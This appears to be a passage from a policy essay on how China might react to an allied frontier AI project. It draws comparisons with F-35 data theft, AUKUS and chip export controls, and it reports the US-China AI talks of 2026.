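China probably would have built stealth fighters even if the F-35 had been a purely American project, because the American lead in stealth was reason enough. It began planning one in the 1990s, when the United States was developing the F-22, which has never been exported. China's first stealth fighter, the J-20, flew in January 2011, years before any F-35 was ready for combat. A smaller Chinese aircraft that looks more like the F-35 followed in 2012.

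The partnership affected how China could steal the technology. In 2016 a Chinese businessman, Su Bin, pleaded guilty in an American court to helping hackers in China steal data on military aircraft. Prosecutors said the F-35 was among the targets. The same year, hackers took about 30 gigabytes of data from a small Australian contractor, including some on the F-35 and the P-8 patrol aircraft. The data was sensitive but not classified, and the Australian government did not publicly identify the culprit.

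Hackers also broke into American companies, so an all-American programme would have leaked too. But partners add more places to attack, and some of their firms have weak defences. British scientists likewise gave Soviet intelligence extra routes into the atomic bomb project. A thief with data on one part of a fighter still needs years and a capable industry to use it, whereas stolen AI model weights are ready to run. In the race model, theft could therefore erase the lead overnight and leave the rival just as hostile.

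### China's own AI groupings

China has responded to American-led technology groupings with organisations of its own and, where it could, with trade restrictions. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, it opposed "forming exclusive groups" to keep other countries from developing AI. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, tentatively headquartered in Shanghai, and warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. China has presented these plans as a way for developing countries to share in the technology.

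Li made his proposal three days after the White House published an AI plan that called for exporting American technology to allies and countering Chinese influence in international bodies. China cannot have designed a new organisation in three days, so the American plan probably affected how Li presented the proposal more than the decision to make it.

Trade restrictions offer a closer comparison, because the United States has acted both with allies and alone, and China retaliated both times. On 30 June 2023 the Netherlands, under American pressure, published export licensing rules for advanced chipmaking machines. Three days later China announced that exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, would require a licence, whatever the destination. In December 2024 the United States tightened its own chip controls, and the next day China banned exports of gallium, germanium and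 antimony to the United States.

| China's response | Was it a reaction to the joint form? | Was it a reaction to American power? |
|---|---|---|
| Diplomatic campaign against AUKUS | Yes, largely to the transfer of reactors to an ally | Partly |
| More nuclear warheads | No good evidence | Probably |
| Stealth fighters | No good evidence | Yes |
| Theft of F-35 data | Partners gave hackers more routes | Yes |
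| A rival AI organisation | Partly; China objects to exclusive groups | Partly |
| Controls on metals | Partly, after the Dutch rules | Yes |

Running the programmes jointly seems to have changed how China responded more than how strongly it responded. It gave China legal arguments, weaker partners to spy on and a reason to organise the countries left out, but there is little sign that it led China to build more weapons. These programmes did little to change the balance of power, so China's response to them cannot rule out a much stronger reaction to a joint project that put the alliance years ahead in AI.

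### The case for pooling anyway

One of the three main replies from supporters of a joint project is that the race already exists, so an alliance can hardly start it. The stealth fighter programmes support this view, since China was responding to US capabilities and would have done so without the partners. But an alliance could still speed up an existing race, and Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is yet racing to build superintelligence.

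Another reply is that a secure lead lets the leader slow down. Forethought thinks that being able to pause for even a few months at a time during very rapid progress could be hugely valuable. The race model supports this, as long as the rival does not become too hostile. But the leader has little reason to slow down if it fears that a stolen model or a cheaper method could erase its advantage.

The third argument is that China would find one partner easier to deal with than many. This would be true if the allies were otherwise going to build several frontier models, each with its own military users. If they were not, an allied project would bring more governments into the negotiations, because the leading Western developers are nearly all American at present and China can already settle most questions with Washington.

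Mueller also suggests that a group without China might still reassure Beijing if the allies seemed likely to restrain the United States. Some allies would reassure Beijing more than others. Japan would be a founder of Forethought's project, and China reacts sharply to Japanese military ambitions. In November 2025, after Japan's prime minister said that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival, China advised its citizens not to travel to Japan and stopped buying Japanese seafood. Japan's place in a military AI project might worry Beijing much as West Germany's place in the Multilateral Force worried Moscow.

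### The talks of September and November 2026

The American and Chinese presidents discussed limits on AI in May 2026 but signed nothing (Stan, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, 2026). They made some progress in September. The two governments held their first dialogue on AI as part of their trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). During his state visit to Washington later that month, Xi told Trump that they could jointly prevent the misuse of AI, according to the Chinese account (Stan, *'Always under human control'*, 2026).

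China and the United States agreed to establish an AI dialogue, hold the next round in November and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Their armed forces would also finish a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. Analysts told CBS News, in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), that such steps could help keep disputes from escalating, although the Trump-Xi summit had produced no major breakthrough. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) lists technology competition among the unresolved questions.

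The next meeting took place in Shenzhen on 19 November. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, and China's suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony was due to expire later that month, according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026). China's account of the meeting nevertheless included a promise of more cooperation on AI. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted the technology to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that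 the disputes over chips and export controls remained.

The most important result for armed forces was an agreement between Trump and Xi, reported by US treasury secretary Scott Bessent, that AI should not take major military actions on its own (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Bessent told CNBC that competition between the US and China would not affect the agreement. There seems to be no public report that the November round of the AI dialogue took place.

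The talks give some support to the view that the race exists with or without an allied frontier project, since the dispute over chips arose without one. They also suggest that American-led groupings do not by themselves prevent cooperation. The EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica in June, and China still agreed to the dialogue and the incident channel three months later. But Pax Silica protects supply chains and does not build military AI, so China had less reason to fear it.

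There is less support for the idea that a lead allows a slower pace. Bessent said that China was probably many years behind in developing its own chip industry, yet he described keeping the American lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Trump did not offer to slow down. A larger lead might change American policy, but the existing one had not done so by November 2026.

Negotiating only with each other, the United States and China moved from unsigned discussions to an incident channel in about four months, without needing any ally's approval. In a project run under Forethought's voting rules, limits on military use might need the support of six founders. China would also have more disagreements to exploit. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero told China Money Network that officials in Beijing already see divisions inside the Trump administration as a cause of the latest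 restrictions, and that China should negotiate "night and day" with the administration's friendlier members before the leaders meet again in Miami in December. With nine governments in the project, China could try the same approach in nine capitals. The members could reduce this problem by appointing a single negotiator, but each would then have to accept limits on its own forces that someone else had negotiated.
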